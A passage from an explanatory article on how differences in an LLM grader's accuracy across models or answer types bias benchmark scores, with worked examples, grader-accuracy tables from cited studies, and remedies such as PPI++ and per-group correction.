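Comparing models is even riskier, because a grader may grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. In a made-up example, model A writes answers as fractions and model B writes them as decimals. The grader accepts 98% of A's correct answers but only 92% of B's, and rejects 98% of wrong answers from both.

| | Model A | Model B |
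|---|---|---|
| True score | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Reported score | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| Corrected with a shared sensitivity of 95% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 80.0% | 82.0% |

B is two points better, but with the shared correction it appears about three points worse. The correction slightly widens the reported gap.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. The models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and two LLM graders judged the answers. In mathematics, the second grader had similar values of J for both models. In biology, both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers.

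| Subject | Grader | J for Gemma's answers | J for Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In the biology comparison, a shared correction could make the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. The graders there are far weaker than the one in the worked example, where J is 0.93. The bias from a shared correction is proportional to 1/J, so the same mismatch would cause less bias with a good grader. Even then, it can reverse a close comparison, as the example with fractions and decimals shows.

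The safest remedy is to label some answers from every model. Fiedler also tested PPI++, a method that bases its estimate on those labels and uses the grader only to refine it. In its simplest form, the method adjusts the human result by the difference between the grader's acceptance rates on the full set and on the labelled answers. If people mark 84% of a model's labelled answers correct, and the grader accepts 81% of those answers but 80% of the full set, the estimate is 84 + (80 − 81) = 83%. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed better than the older formula when the grader was weak. It requires more labelling, because labels for one model's answers can't be used for another's.

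Researchers don't always have labels for every group they compare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* applied the older formula to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, to estimate how often two reviewers made a similar point. The error rates came from 164 labelled pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers. The paper assumes that the same rates apply to those pairs, and describes this assumption as plausible but untested.

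The mix of questions can cause the same problem within a single model. Suppose a grader accepts 99% of correct whole numbers but only 80% of correct formulas, and rejects 98% of wrong answers of either kind. A labelled sample with equal numbers of correct whole numbers and correct formulas gives a sensitivity of 89.5%. If 90% of the correct answers on the actual benchmark are formulas, the sensitivity there is only 81.9%. A model with a true score of 70% would then get a reported score of 57.9%. Correcting that score with the sample's sensitivity would raise it to 63.9%, which is about six points too low. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates separately for each group of answers, correcting each group's score, and then averaging the corrected scores, weighted by group size.
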